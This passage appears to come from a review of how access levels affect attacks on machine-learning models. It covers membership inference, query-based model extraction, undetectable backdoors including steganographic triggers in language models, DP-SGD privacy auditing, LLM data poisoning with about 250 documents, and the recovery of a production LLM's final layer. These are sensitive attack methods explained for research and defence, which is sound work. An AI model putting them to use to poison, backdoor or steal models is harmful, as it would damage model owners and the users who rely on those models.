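The new attack clearly beat LiRA on Purchase-100. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it found 13.7% of the members, while LiRA found 4.7%. On FashionMNIST the difference is within the margin of error. On MNIST-Odd the attack lost to LiRA, even though Suri and colleagues chose squared-error loss there because it suits the theory's quadratic assumption. An optimal test can't lose to one that uses less information, so either some other assumption fails or the attack approximates the optimal score poorly.

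The attack also uses knowledge of every training record except $z$, and LiRA doesn't. To separate this advantage from that of the parameters, Suri and colleagues ran a black-box attack with the same knowledge on a smaller version of Purchase-100. It scored 0.737, against 0.791 for the attack with parameter access, and they credit the difference mainly to the parameters. But in the same comparison, plain LiRA scored 0.767 without the extra knowledge, and LiRA adapted to use it scored 0.633. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the best black-box attack with that knowledge must score at least 0.767. The parameters therefore account for an advantage of at most about 0.02.

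Outside attackers would struggle to use the method. When the attacker knew 90% of the other records instead of all of them, the method's score fell from 0.791 to 0.733, and with 80% it fell to 0.692. The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and the approximations that avoid storing it are slow. Suri and colleagues offer the attack as a tool for auditors, who can often see both the parameters and the training data. They say it is still unclear how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one.

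### Later papers on the dispute

Both theorems can be correct because they make different assumptions about training. Neither set of assumptions fits large language models well, since developers usually train them with other algorithms, such as Adam, and stop long before the parameters reach a stationary state.

The older result still shapes what researchers study. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, cite it as a reason to review only black-box attacks, which they describe as nearly as effective as white-box ones. Their other reason, that attackers seldom have the parameters, concerns who has access and doesn't depend on that result. *ImpMIA* (2025) disputes this second reason, pointing to the many models whose parameters anyone can download. Its attack tries to rebuild the parameters as a weighted combination of gradients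 from candidate records, in which the real members should get large weights.

In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) call the 2019 framework's assumptions mild and extend it to models of networks, such as accounts linked by payments, where each prediction draws on a record's neighbours. The attacker then needs the losses on the records around $z$ as well as the loss on $z$ itself, because including $z$ changes them all. The attacker can still get these losses from the model's outputs.

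In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) ran the Inverse Hessian Attack on image models that they had fine-tuned on small datasets. LiRA did best in most settings, but the Inverse Hessian Attack did best on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images in two classes, when the model had many training examples per class. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the attack's access to all the other training records, so their result doesn't isolate the value of access to the parameters either.

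*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who has a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. By comparing the parameters before and after an update, the attacker can see which way the batch moved them and test whether the gradient of $z$ contributed to that change. Records whose gradients differ most from the average are the easiest to detect. The test does not require a stationary state. An attacker who can only query the checkpoints sees only the loss on $z$ at each one.

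### How many queries copy a linear model

The difference between black-box and white-box access disappears if queries reveal the parameters. Say the bank scores payments with a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where $x$ has $d$ features, and shows the exact score. Submitting all zeros returns $b$. Submitting a 1 for the first feature and zeros for the rest returns $w_1+b$. Repeating this for each feature and subtracting $b$ gives all the weights. That takes $d+1$ queries, or 101 for a model with 100 features. Fewer queries can't be enough, because each answer supplies one equation and there are $d+1$ unknowns.

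Turning the score into a probability doesn't stop an attacker from copying the bank's model. In logistic regression, the model returns $p=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, and the attacker recovers $f(x)$ as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Rounding the probability makes the copy less precise, though the attacker can recover some of the lost precision with more queries.

If the service returns only "fraud" or "genuine", the attacker sees only whether $f(x)$ is positive. Doubling $w$ and $b$ changes no label, so the attacker can't learn their scale, but a copy can give the same labels without it. The attacker starts with one input of each label and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them, each time keeping the half that contains the boundary. Twenty steps locate a boundary point to within about a millionth of the starting distance. With 100 features, 100 such points in general position determine the boundary, which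 takes roughly 2,000 queries.

No other method can do much better, because each label gives at most one bit and specifying 100 numbers to 20 bits each takes 2,000 bits. Hiding the scores therefore raises the number of queries needed about twentyfold. At 100 queries a day, the attack takes 20 days instead of two. It might become impossible for the card thief, who risks a card with every query.

### Exact copies of neural networks

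The theorems on neural networks mostly concern ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model, and $d+1$ queries recover that local linear function. When one neuron in the first layer switches, the slope changes, and the change reveals that neuron's weights up to a constant factor. For example, the one-neuron network $3\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$ has slope $(0,0)$ when the neuron is off and $(6,-3)$ when it is on, a difference of three times the weights $(2,-1)$.

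In a larger network, the attacker can't tell from the difference on which side of the boundary the neuron is active. They have to work that out separately, then remove the layer's effect mathematically and repeat the process for the next layer.

*Navigating the Deep* (2025) lists the favourable conditions needed to copy a network through queries. The network consists of fully connected ReLU layers, the attacker knows its architecture and can submit any list of real numbers, and the service returns raw outputs computed with 64-bit arithmetic. The attacker aims for a copy whose relative error is at most $\epsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. The copy's parameters needn't match the original's, since different parameters can compute the same function.

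Later attacks need less information from the outputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks whose neurons pass on negative sums at a different slope instead of setting them to zero. It shows that an attacker who sees only the top few scores can copy such a network, with the number of queries and amount of computing growing polynomially (as a fixed power of the network's size). The number of scores shown makes no significant difference to this growth, so showing only the top few offers little protection against this attack.

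It is less certain that a model can be extracted in polynomial time from labels alone. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that a method presented at Eurocrypt 2025 achieved this, but points out a gap in that result. Some neurons are active on almost every input, so the attacker rarely sees them switch. Even one of these can block the attack, and ignoring it leaves a noticeable error in the copy. The chance of observing a switch falls exponentially with depth, so an attack that waits for one becomes impractical on deep networks. The argument does not rule out another method that avoids the wait.

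Model extraction now takes less computation. An attacker who sees only labels has to collect many points where the decision boundary bends and sort them by the neuron that causes each bend. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up this sorting and reports that extraction runs several orders of magnitude faster. Its tests covered fully connected networks and LeNet-5, an early digit recogniser. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) makes it more efficient to recover the neurons' signs.

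Counting bits also gives a minimum number of queries for recovering a neural network's parameters. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters, or 1.9 million bits at 32 bits each. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so determining an arbitrary set of such parameters takes at least 580,000 queries. If the model returns ten 64-bit scores instead, each response carries up to 640 bits, and the minimum falls to 3,000. A copy that only has to behave similarly on ordinary inputs may need far fewer queries in either case.

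None of these results gives the number of queries needed to copy a deployed language model exactly. Such a model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't make the tiny input changes needed to measure a slope. Its architecture is also more complicated than a stack of ReLU layers, and the provider may not disclose that architecture. The missing theorem doesn't show that deployed models are safe, because an approximate copy is often enough for an attacker.

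### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Read access to parameters can also help the defender, because a buyer can inspect a model before using it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether inspection could reliably reveal a backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details. It could sell this service to applicants without access to the bank's server.

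A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Here, a "black-box" inspector can only query the model, and a "white-box" inspector can also read its parameters.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The firm builds a signature check into the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several amounts, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

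The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes, but finding one that triggers the backdoor would require forging a digital signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Someone who sees several altered applications still can't produce a new one.

Retraining the model briefly on the bank's own data may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any network, there is another of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change at all under gradient descent. Its weights are redundant, so altering any single one doesn't change the output, and every gradient is zero. A bank that looked at the gradients would have good reason to be suspicious. The signature check may also be visible to anyone who reads the model, because the black-box theorem doesn't guarantee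 that it is hidden from them.

### Backdoors that survive reading the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two simple kinds of model, reading the weights doesn't help either. One kind uses random Fourier features. The trainer draws random vectors $g_i$ and phases $b_i$, computes $\cos(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i))$ for each pair, and learns a weight for each result. The sign of the weighted sum is the model's decision.

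A dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\varphi+\pi)=-\cos\varphi$, every feature changes sign, and so does the decision. Even an inspector with the weights, the architecture and the training data would have to solve certain lattice problems to tell the altered random numbers from properly drawn ones. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, and much of post-quantum cryptography depends on them.

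The other construction is for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons and relies on the hardness of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis. In both constructions the key is added to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it themselves. The signature version does not have this weakness.

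These models are much simpler than the networks companies usually deploy. The weights in their hidden layers are random and never trained, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive such training.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, allow any training method but add a later step in which the seller obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that it computes the same thing but is very hard to understand. A seller might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or training data. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of the same size that do the same thing.

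A model with a backdoor behaves slightly differently from an honest one, so the proof uses an intermediate model. This model runs part of its input through a generator and compares the output with a stored number. If the stored number is truly random, almost certainly no input matches it, and the model behaves exactly like the honest one. Obfuscation then hides the check. The backdoored model instead stores a number that the generator produced from a secret seed. Nobody can efficiently tell the two numbers apart, but anyone who knows the seed can pass the check. An added signature check stops others from reusing the trigger.

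| Backdoor | Models it covers | What the inspector can have | Main assumption | Can others reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any classifier | queries and answers | one-way functions exist | no |
| Random Fourier features | one layer of random cosines | parameters and training data | certain lattice problems are hard | yes |
| Random ReLU network | one layer of random neurons | parameters and training data | sparse principal component analysis is hard | yes |
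| Obfuscated network | any network the seller obfuscates | parameters | one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist | no |

Language models need a different kind of trigger, because text has no last digits that can be changed unnoticed. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, to place the trigger in the wording of a prompt. The model switches to harmful behaviour when it receives that prompt. The researchers' theorem assumes that a suitable way of hiding the message exists. They call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to future work.

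### What a buyer can still do

The theorems rule out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor. They don't show that ordinary models contain backdoors, or that ordinary backdoors are this well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would usually fail their standard, because statistical methods can detect the traces. A buyer can also refuse an obfuscated model, which removes the condition that Kalavasis and colleagues rely on.

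A buyer can defend against a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and a seller who knows how much noise the buyer adds can design a larger trigger.

Another defence is to make the seller prove that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the Fourier-feature backdoor changes only those. The simplest solution is for the buyer to supply them. This defence suits a buyer who only needs computing power, but not one who is paying for the seller's expertise, because then there is no agreed procedure to check.

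## Experiments that vary access and measure the attack

Few deployed models meet the assumptions of those proofs, but researchers can experiment on any model they can train. The most useful experiments vary the access while keeping the model and the attacker's goal the same. Privacy research has good examples because its results can be compared with a proven maximum.

### A guaranteed maximum

That maximum comes from differential privacy, the limit on a single record's influence described above. To define it exactly, let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

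$$P[M(D')\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,P[M(D)\in S]+\delta$$

$\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000. If we ignore it, $\epsilon=2$ means that no result is more than $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely with the record as without it. Someone who starts out thinking the record is equally likely to be in or out can end up at most 88% sure. At $\epsilon=8$ the ratio can be almost 3,000, so the guarantee rules out very little.

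Developers usually get such a guarantee from DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise before each step. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees the parameters after every step, chooses the gradient that the extra record contributes, and picks all the other data. Hardly any attacker has that much access, so many researchers suspected that DP-SGD protects data much better than its $\epsilon$ implies, and some trained models with $\epsilon$ as high as 100,000.

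Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, tested this suspicion by building the attackers and giving them more access in stages.

### Estimating ε from guesses

In each trial, the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one example, and the trainer secretly picks one and trains a model on it. The attacker then gets whatever access the setting allows and guesses which dataset the trainer used.

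The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker says "included" when it was, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker says so when it wasn't. If $S$ is the set of results that make the attacker say "included", the definition of differential privacy gives $\text{TPR}\le e^{\epsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$, and therefore

$$\epsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

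If an attack has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2, the training procedure's $\epsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 1.1. Applying the same argument to guesses of "not included" gives a bound of $\ln(0.8/0.4)$, or about 0.7, and researchers use the larger bound.

These rates come from a limited number of trained models, so researchers replace each one with the cautious end of its confidence interval. If the rates of 0.6 and 0.2 came from 1,000 models of each kind, the 95% intervals would lower the estimate from 1.1 to about 0.92. With 100 models of each kind, the estimate would be about 0.53.

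The correction is much larger when the attacker rarely says "included". In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with a guarantee of $\epsilon=4$, the TPR was 1.7% and the FPR 0.2%. The raw rates give an $\epsilon$ of about 2.1, but the reported lower bound was 0.31. Even an attacker who guessed right in all 1,000 trials would get a lower bound of only 5.6. A low measured $\epsilon$ can therefore mean that little information leaked, that the attack was poor, or that there were too few trials.

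### Six settings

Nasr and colleagues used CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a set of shopping records called Purchase.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Measured $\epsilon$ (guarantee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | final model's outputs | nothing; the extra example is an ordinary one | 0.31 (4), CIFAR-10 |
| Static poison | final model | one specially made example | above API access on all three datasets |
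| Intermediate poison | model after every step | the same kind of example | 0.25 (2), Purchase |
| Adaptive poison | model after every step | a new example at every step | 0.37 (2), Purchase |
| Gradient | model after every step | the gradient itself | 0.3 (1) |
| Dataset | model after every step | the gradient, all other data and the training settings | 3.6 (4) |

On MNIST with a guarantee of $\epsilon=2$, the attacker with API access did no better than chance, so the measured $\epsilon$ was close to zero. It was close to 2 for the attacker who controlled the dataset, which is the attacker the proof assumes. A better analysis therefore cannot prove a much smaller $\epsilon$ without restricting that attacker.

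The first two attackers both judge the final model by its loss on the extra example, but they differ in where that example comes from. In the static setting, the attacker trains stand-in models and uses them to design an example that will affect the real model unusually strongly. The higher score therefore comes from controlling one training example, not from seeing more of the model.

In the last setting, the attacker chooses data that the untrained model already labels perfectly and sets the size of the training steps to zero. The other examples then don't disturb the planted signal. The model learns nothing, so no developer would train one this way. Nasr and colleagues ran this attack a million times and the other attacks 1,000 times each, so part of its stronger result may come from smaller sampling error.

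### Why the intermediate models added little

Two attackers each planted a single example before training began and looked only at the model's loss on it. The attacker who saw the model after every step did only slightly better than the one who saw only the final model. The final loss already reflects every time the model trained on that example, so the earlier losses mostly repeat the same information.

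The intermediate models were more useful to an attacker who could design a new example in response to them after each step. On Purchase, this raised the measured $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 0.37.

An attacker who looks only at the loss also ignores most of the information in the parameters. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compared every update with the gradient the attacker had planted, because an update that includes the gradient should align more closely with it. On CIFAR-10 with a guarantee of $\epsilon = 8$, this attack measured an $\epsilon$ of 7.09, whereas the 2021 attack had measured less than 1 with the same guarantee and similar access.

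Better statistics account for part of the increase. The general formula for $\epsilon$ depends on very rare outcomes, which researchers can observe only with a huge number of trials. But the noise in DP-SGD follows a known bell curve, so researchers can estimate its centre and width from common outcomes and use them to calculate the rare ones. With the general formula, the new attack would have scored 5.07 instead of 7.09. Every training step also counted as a trial, so two training runs were enough instead of thousands.

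Nasr, Hayes and colleagues then trained 1,000 models with a planted image and 1,000 without it, and let the attacker see only the final output for that image. With this reduced access, but the same type of network and the same guarantee of $\epsilon = 8$, the measured $\epsilon$ fell from 7.09 to about 1.6. On a dataset of random pixels and labels, it fell from 7.12 to nothing detectable.

The stronger attacker in that comparison could also insert gradients, so two kinds of access changed at once. An intermediate test separated their effects. On this type of network, an attacker who saw every update but could plant only images still came close to the guarantee for values below 10, so most of the difference there came from seeing the updates. On a simpler network, restricting the attacker to images weakened the attack much more.

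DP-SGD also trains on randomly chosen batches, and Nasr and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of this randomness from the effect of hiding the updates. Outputs can reveal a great deal when training adds no noise. In models trained with clipping alone, the output-only attack measured values between 23 and 41.

### When the final model is enough

An attacker who sees only the final model may score low because hiding the intermediate models protects the data, or because nobody has found the right attack. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) showed in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* that the second explanation is correct in at least one case.

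Their attacker picks one of the model's parameters before training. At every step, the attacker inserts a gradient of the maximum length $C$ that points along this parameter alone. Leaving out the step size, $T$ steps move the parameter by $TC$. The noise at each step has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, and independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the total noise is $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C$. The ratio of signal to noise in the final model is

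$$\frac{TC}{\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C}=\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

An attacker who sees every step has $T$ separate readings, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of $1/\sigma$. The best way to combine equally reliable readings is to add them, and the final parameter already contains their sum, so seeing the intermediate models doesn't help. With 250 steps and $\sigma=16$, an attacker who sees every step and one who sees only the final model both get a ratio of about 1.

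This works in large networks because ordinary examples barely change any single parameter. In a network with only 68 parameters, choosing a parameter at random was not good enough, so the attacker had to simulate the training to find one that the other data barely changed.

The measured $\epsilon$ matched the guarantee only when the attacker inserted the gradient at every step. With an insertion every 5 or 25 steps, the noise from the steps in between hid part of the signal. Cebere and colleagues then let an artificial attacker design the loss function too, so that later steps would amplify the first disturbance. With large batches and little noise, the measured $\epsilon$ again matched the guarantee. With small batches and much noise it fell short, which suggests that hiding the intermediate models gives some protection in that setting. *It's Our Loss* (2024) independently found a worst-case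 loss function for which hiding them gives no protection.

An attacker who can only supply training examples may be unable to produce the gradients that Cebere and colleagues inserted. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much closer to the guarantee without inserting gradients, by choosing the model's starting parameters to make the planted example stand out. With a guarantee of 10, they measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. The privacy proof holds for any starting point, so it covers this attacker. Developers often start from a model that someone else published, which gives the publisher this kind of control.

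| Experiment | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Guarantee | Measured $\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | every step | a gradient | 8 | below 1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | every step | a gradient | 8 | 7.09 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | final outputs | one example | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | final model | one example and the starting parameters | 10 | 4.96 |

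The first two rows describe nearly the same access, but their results differ by a factor of more than seven. A measured $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on what that access allows, and a better attack can raise it. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (2024) reports another improvement that needs only the final model. It also notes that "final model" can mean either the outputs from an API or the published weights. A low $\epsilon$ measured using only outputs is weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe.

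*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on such measurements. Only one reached the guarantee for DP-SGD when the attacker could plant an example but see only the final model, and it covered only logistic regression. Methods that need a single training run take little enough computation to use on large models, but their measurements still fall well short of the guarantee. The best measured an ε of about 4.5 against a guarantee of 8, even when the attacker could insert gradients and see every training step.

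The review also disputes the confidence intervals in both papers by Nasr and colleagues and in the one by Annamalai and De Cristofaro. These papers tried many decision thresholds but reported intervals that are valid only for a single threshold fixed in advance. The 2023 paper acknowledges that choosing the threshold on the same data makes the bound technically invalid. The gap between 7.09 and 1.6 is too large to be explained by this problem, but small differences between settings are less reliable.

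### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

In the privacy experiments, one planted example was enough because the attacker only wanted to detect its presence. Changing a model's behaviour usually takes more examples, and researchers used to state the amount as a share of the training data. For example, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough to make a language model produce gibberish on cue.

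Large models look safe when the data an attacker must control is stated as a percentage of the training set, because the same percentage of a larger dataset is more documents. At about 1,700 tokens per document, 0.001% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens is roughly 90,000 documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Because results vary from run to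 run, they trained three models for each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents.

With 100 documents the backdoor was unreliable. With 250 it worked at every size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

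The larger models had more parameters and more training data, and either could have affected the result. To separate the two, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data instead.

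This may be because the trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, so extra clean documents reduce the proportion of poisoned ones without teaching the model anything that contradicts them.

If this holds generally, a percentage is a poor measure of access to training data. Suppose outsiders can change 0.001% of a dataset. That is about 70 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, fewer than the number that proved unreliable, and about 1,500 for the 13-billion-parameter model, six times the number that worked. The same percentage would leave the smaller model fairly safe from this attack and the larger one exposed. An access record should therefore give both the number of documents that outsiders can change and the size of the dataset.

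The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for the largest current models, which have many more parameters and are trained on far more text. It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, whereas a backdoor that makes it write subtly insecure code or ignore its safety training might need more documents.

Souly and colleagues tested the models they trained from scratch right after this first stage of training. Developers normally train a model further to turn it into an assistant, which could weaken a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues included this later training, and their gibberish attack survived it at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, but they didn't test whether an attack using a fixed number of documents would survive at every model size.

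The researchers also placed the poisoned documents in the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering, and may need to publish many more than 250 for 250 to get through. Scans of the web can help to show how much public training data outsiders can edit, which is a separate question.

### Labels, top scores and all scores

A company has more control over what its own model returns than over what strangers publish. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how restricting what a model returns affects an attack. They tried to make an image classifier with 1,000 classes give a specific wrong label without knowing its parameters, while changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range.

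| What the model returns | Attacks that succeeded | Median number of queries | Time at 10,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | just over a day |
| the top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 5 days |
| the top class only | 90% | about 2.7 million | 9 months |

An attacker who sees all the scores can estimate which small changes to a picture raise the score of the desired wrong label. If the model returns only the top score, the attacker normally can't see that label's score at first, and so starts from a picture that really belongs to the wrong class and gradually turns it into the intended picture while keeping the wrong label on top. With no scores at all, the attacker has to estimate one by adding random noise many times and counting how often the wrong label remains, which is why the number of queries rises so sharply.

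Without the scores, the attack needed about 230 times as many queries, but its success rate hardly fell. The protection from hiding scores therefore depended on how many queries an attacker could make. At 10,000 queries a day, an attacker could still succeed within a year. At 100 a day, the label-only attack would take more than 70 years, while an attacker with all the scores would need about four months.

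Later attacks narrowed the gap. One label-only attack mostly beat the earlier top-score method, because researchers had worked harder on the label-only problem. It also mostly beat Suya and colleagues' top-k attack.

The 230-fold difference therefore partly reflected how good label-only attacks were in 2018. A provider that removed its scores because of that figure would have overestimated the lasting protection. According to NIST, recent attacks need under 1,000 queries, less than a tenth of what Ilyas and colleagues needed with every score available.

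All these results concern image classifiers and attackers who, unlike the card thief, lose nothing when an attempt fails.

### Part of a production language model

Detailed outputs can also reveal parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of commercial language models through their public interfaces.

Before choosing a token, the model summarises the text so far as a list $h$ of $d$ numbers. It then multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

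$$z=Wh$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than $d$. A model might return 50,000 scores calculated from only 2,048 numbers, so the scores can't vary freely.

For example, if there are three tokens and $d=2$, each answer is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Someone who collects enough answers will notice this and conclude that $d$ is 2. The orientation of the plane also reveals $W$, except for the choice of coordinates within the plane. In a real model, an attacker collects the scores for more than $d$ different prompts and counts how many independent directions they contain.

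Commercial services didn't return all the scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. Although each feature looked harmless separately, combining them exposes every score, as in the hosted-model example above.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI confirmed the values of $d$ they found, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found $d$ for the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo, but withheld the number at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost less than $2,000, but didn't do it.

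For a model with $d=2{,}048$ and 50,000 tokens, the matrix has about 100 million entries. Extracting these confidential numbers costs $20, but it doesn't give the attacker a working copy of the model, because the method doesn't recover the earlier layers, which turn a text into $h$ and do most of the model's computation. Knowing $d$ mainly helps outsiders estimate how large the model is.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped customers from combining token biases with reported probabilities in the way the attack required. Few customers needed both features at once, so most were unaffected.

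Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only the chosen token, with no probabilities, can still work out the scores by adjusting the bias until the choice changes. Returning less detail makes the attack take more queries, much as hiding the scores of an image classifier does. The attack also depends on control over the bias, which would be missing from an access record that lists only what the model returns.

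Copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers needs neither probabilities nor biases, so these changes did little to prevent it.

### Access that researchers grant themselves

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose the attacker's access or used an interface they already knew was open. This makes the comparisons clean, but the experiments don't measure how common such access is. Participants in federated learning can often send gradients and see intermediate models, so the stronger privacy attacks are relevant in that setting. A bank that trains its fraud classifier on its own servers normally doesn't let outsiders do either.

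The number of successful attacks in a table doesn't show how many deployed systems are vulnerable. A 90% success rate with 2.7 million queries is irrelevant to a service that blocks unknown users after 100 queries, and a poisoning attack that needs 250 documents fails against a developer who uses no outside text. To find out how many systems have restrictions like these, researchers have to ask the systems' operators or examine the systems directly.

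## What 271 practitioners said about who can reach their models

Earlier surveys of people who build machine-learning systems were mostly about which attacks they feared. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners who could reach the training data, parameters, inputs and outputs of a system they were working on. They also asked how many queries an outsider could make and how much of the training data came from public sources.

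The researchers analysed these replies twice, in a preprint of November 2023 and in a paper for the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. In the preprint, they reported that outsiders could attempt black-box evasion on 4.1% of the systems. In the conference paper, the figure was 34.6%, because they based it on the answers to different survey questions.

### Who answered, and about what

Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid participants through Twitter and LinkedIn ads, personal contacts, and Slack communities for machine-learning engineers. Anyone currently working with AI could take part, except people who said they only used tools like ChatGPT. Ten people with industry experience tested the anonymous questionnaire first. Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered all 43 questions.

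More than three quarters of the respondents' companies were headquartered in North America or Europe, and about a third had fewer than 50 employees. Healthcare (15.5%), cybersecurity (13.7%) and the car industry (9.2%) were well represented. Only 4.8%, or about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance, so the survey offers little evidence about systems like the bank's fraud classifier.

Only 51.7% of respondents had a model in production. Most of the others were preparing to deploy one, starting to develop one, or still deciding what to use it for. They could only report who had access during development or guess who would have it later. Respondents with several projects had to choose one, "for example your favorite", so the projects aren't a random sample of the systems these companies run.

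### The most common access profiles

The conference paper classes each asset as either open or closed to third parties and lists the most common combinations.

| What third parties can reach | Share of all 271 | Share of the 203 who answered for all four assets |
|---|---|---|
| inference inputs and outputs | 32.8% | 43.8% |
| nothing | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| inference inputs only | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| everything except the parameters | 2.6% | 3.4% |
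| everything except the training data | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| everything | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| other combinations | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| incomplete answer | 25.1% | |

Among complete answers, 44% of systems let third parties submit inputs and see outputs, and about a third gave them no access. Applying these percentages to the whole sample assumes that the 68 people who skipped a question resemble those who didn't, but some may have skipped because the answer was confidential. Across the whole sample, the share of systems that let third parties submit inputs and see outputs would be 33% if none of those 68 systems did, and 58% if all of them did.

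The row for inference inputs only is probably mislabelled. The rows in which third parties can submit inputs add up to 46.4% of respondents, but Grosse and colleagues report elsewhere that third parties can query only 39.5% of the models. The numbers fit if the 7.4% in the inputs-only row are systems whose outputs outsiders can see but which take no inputs from them, such as a published forecast. The rows with open inputs then add up to 39.0%, and those with open outputs to 46.4%, though this is below the 49.1% reported for outputs.

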